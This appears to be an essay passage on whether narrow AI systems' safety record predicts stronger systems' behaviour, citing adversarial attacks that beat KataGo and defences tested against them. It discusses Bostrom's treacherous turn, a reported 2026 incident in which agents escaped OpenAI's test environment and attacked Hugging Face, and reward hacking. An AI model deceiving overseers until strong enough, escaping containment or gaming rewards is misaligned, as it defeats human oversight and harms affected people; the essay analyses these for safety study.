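A game-playing program can be superhuman without being reliable. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which means beating strong opponents, from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. A program can win almost all its normal games and still play terribly in some positions, and an opponent who knows how to reach those positions can beat it repeatedly.

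*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports such positions in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but it could not read the network's internal numbers.

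The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The team then added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from doing this, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The hand-written rule completely blocked the behaviour it described, but when the researchers repeated the training against the protected version, they got a different attack that the rule did not affect. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

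The attacking program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

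KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. KataGo's network processes the board by combining small local patterns, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table combines both teams' results with one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the later study.

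| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the best attacker listed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

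For comparison, Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for the December 2023 version. The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so it could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

The defences did some good. More search made KataGo harder to beat, and attackers needed more computing power against the trained versions. A new attacker beat the version from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the particular attacks used in training. But none of the defences enabled KataGo to handle rings in general, a skill that Tseng and colleagues say a person can easily explain to a beginner.

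They also found a new weakness. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking one back. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Go should be an easy place to build a robust system, because an attacker has few possible moves and the program trains against an opponent from the start. If being strong doesn't make a program reliable there, it would be unwise to assume that it will for a car or a trading program. Still, all these attacks did was make KataGo lose games. KataGo can act in only a few ways, which limits the harm from its failures however badly it plays. A trading program also has few ways to act, but a bad order costs money.

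### What a good record can show

Bostrom doubts that the good behaviour of weak systems is much evidence of how strong ones will behave. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines decades in which automated cars and other machines have occasional accidents but get safer as they get smarter. Developers then build a far more intelligent system, test it in a restricted environment, see it cooperate and release it. But a system that understands its situation could cooperate because it is too weak to do anything else, and stop once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

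The argument doesn't require the earlier record to be false or badly kept. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that systems of some design are safe at any strength, and let $D$ be the hypothesis that they become dangerous above a threshold that nobody has reached. Both predict a clean record so far, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(D\mid\text{record})}{P(S\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(D)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid D)}{P(\text{record}\mid S)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(S)}.$$

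A thousand more years of safe chess programs would leave the ratio unchanged.

The traffic experiment is a small example of such a threshold. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging properly and had no warning of what the larger ones would do. The larger networks had only found a policy with a better score, so this was not deception. Ofria's digital organisms, which copied themselves slowly in the test environment and quickly outside it, are closer to a treacherous turn.

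Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, draws the opposite lesson from the record. *Superintelligence 13* quotes him as saying that AIs "have not yet made a decision that its human creators have regretted". If they ever do, he expects people to change the algorithms, as engineers do with any other machine. His claim about regret is no longer true, if it ever was. Cruise must have regretted its car's decision to pull over with a woman underneath it. But Cruise then changed the software, as Kelly would have predicted.

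Kelly's case is strong for systems that can't interfere with their own correction, which includes every narrow system discussed so far. People caused the delays in correcting benefit programs and hospital software. Bostrom's argument matters for systems that can recognise a test and plan around it, and the record of systems that can't do this provides little evidence about those that can. Engineers should retest each stronger version of a narrow system instead of relying on the weaker version's record.

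### Building only tools

If narrow systems stay contained even when they are very strong, people could choose to build only those. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argue for roughly this. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark defines "tool AI" as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would put the heaviest regulation and legal liability on systems that have all three.

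Superhuman game programs support the idea that a system can be very intelligent and still safe if it lacks generality. So does AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which transformed a field of biology without needing to act in the world.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that agents, which choose actions themselves, will outcompete tool AIs, which only advise. An agent saves the time and cost of having a person carry out the advice. It can also become more intelligent by choosing what to look at, which calculations to run and what data to learn from.

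Both pressures appear in systems already described. Google let its cooling software act directly so that operators wouldn't have to carry out its recommendations. KataGo's network without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It becomes superhuman when a search program selects which continuations to examine. Those selections are actions of the kind Gwern means, although they happen inside the computer.

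But neither system became more general. Google's software gained authority over cooling equipment, but it still couldn't do anything else. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on low autonomy than to relying on narrow scope. Companies may also want generality, since one system that does many jobs can be cheaper than many separate tools, and the spread of general-purpose agents suggests that this pressure is strong too. Aguirre could accept all of this, because the laws he proposes are meant to change what companies find profitable. It is harder to say whether governments could enforce those laws than whether narrow tools can be safe.

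### Ordinary engineering controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put less weight on limiting what systems are capable of. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system, and they can use audits, monitoring, restricted access, automatic fail-safes and circuit breakers to control it. Engineers developed many of these methods for other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that the only choices are a perfectly aligned machine and a person who approves every action.

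They also doubt that a system with a badly wrong understanding of its goal would ever get much power. Before anyone trusted it with important decisions, it would have to handle less important ones well, and people would notice there if it took instructions too literally. Companies have good reason to insist on this first step, because unreliable products lose money.

Much of the record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Price limits work on any trading program, the cooling systems had separate checks, and Waymo withdrew its cars from motorways when their software could not recognise closed lanes. The faults that lasted for years are harder to fit. Early use did not expose the health-cost algorithm's fault, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately. Knight Capital did not enforce its own trading limit, despite having a strong financial reason to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly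 answer that these cases are arguments for better audits and stricter rules, which they favour.

Their account is weakest where a system improves quickly. A smaller version of the traffic policy that stopped cars would have passed a low-stakes trial. A trial is good evidence only about the version tested, so a company that replaces its model every few months has to repeat the trial each time.

### What the general-purpose agents add

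OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that in July 2026, general-purpose agents left OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No chess program has caused this kind of containment failure. But the agents combined strong search with far broader knowledge and more ways to act than a narrow system has, so the incident can't show which of these made the difference.

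The incident also doesn't show that a chess program might do the same if it became stronger. Chess programs have been getting stronger for decades, and that record is better evidence on that point. The incident is evidence against an assumption that a person might have formed by watching narrow systems, that a test environment will contain anything placed inside it. Controlled evidence about general-purpose systems is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers two studies of reward hacking and describes their combined signal as consistent but weak.

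AlphaEvolve's logic puzzle is more informative about narrow systems because the evolved programs could only put questions to the three guards. The language model that proposed the questions, however, drew on far wider knowledge.

Companies can add such knowledge to older narrow systems without changing the systems' task. For example, a shop might replace the table of 3,375 numbers in its pricing program with a language model. The program's limits on the highest and lowest prices would work as before. But the table held only estimates of profit, while the language model would have learned from a great deal of text about how cartels work and avoid detection.
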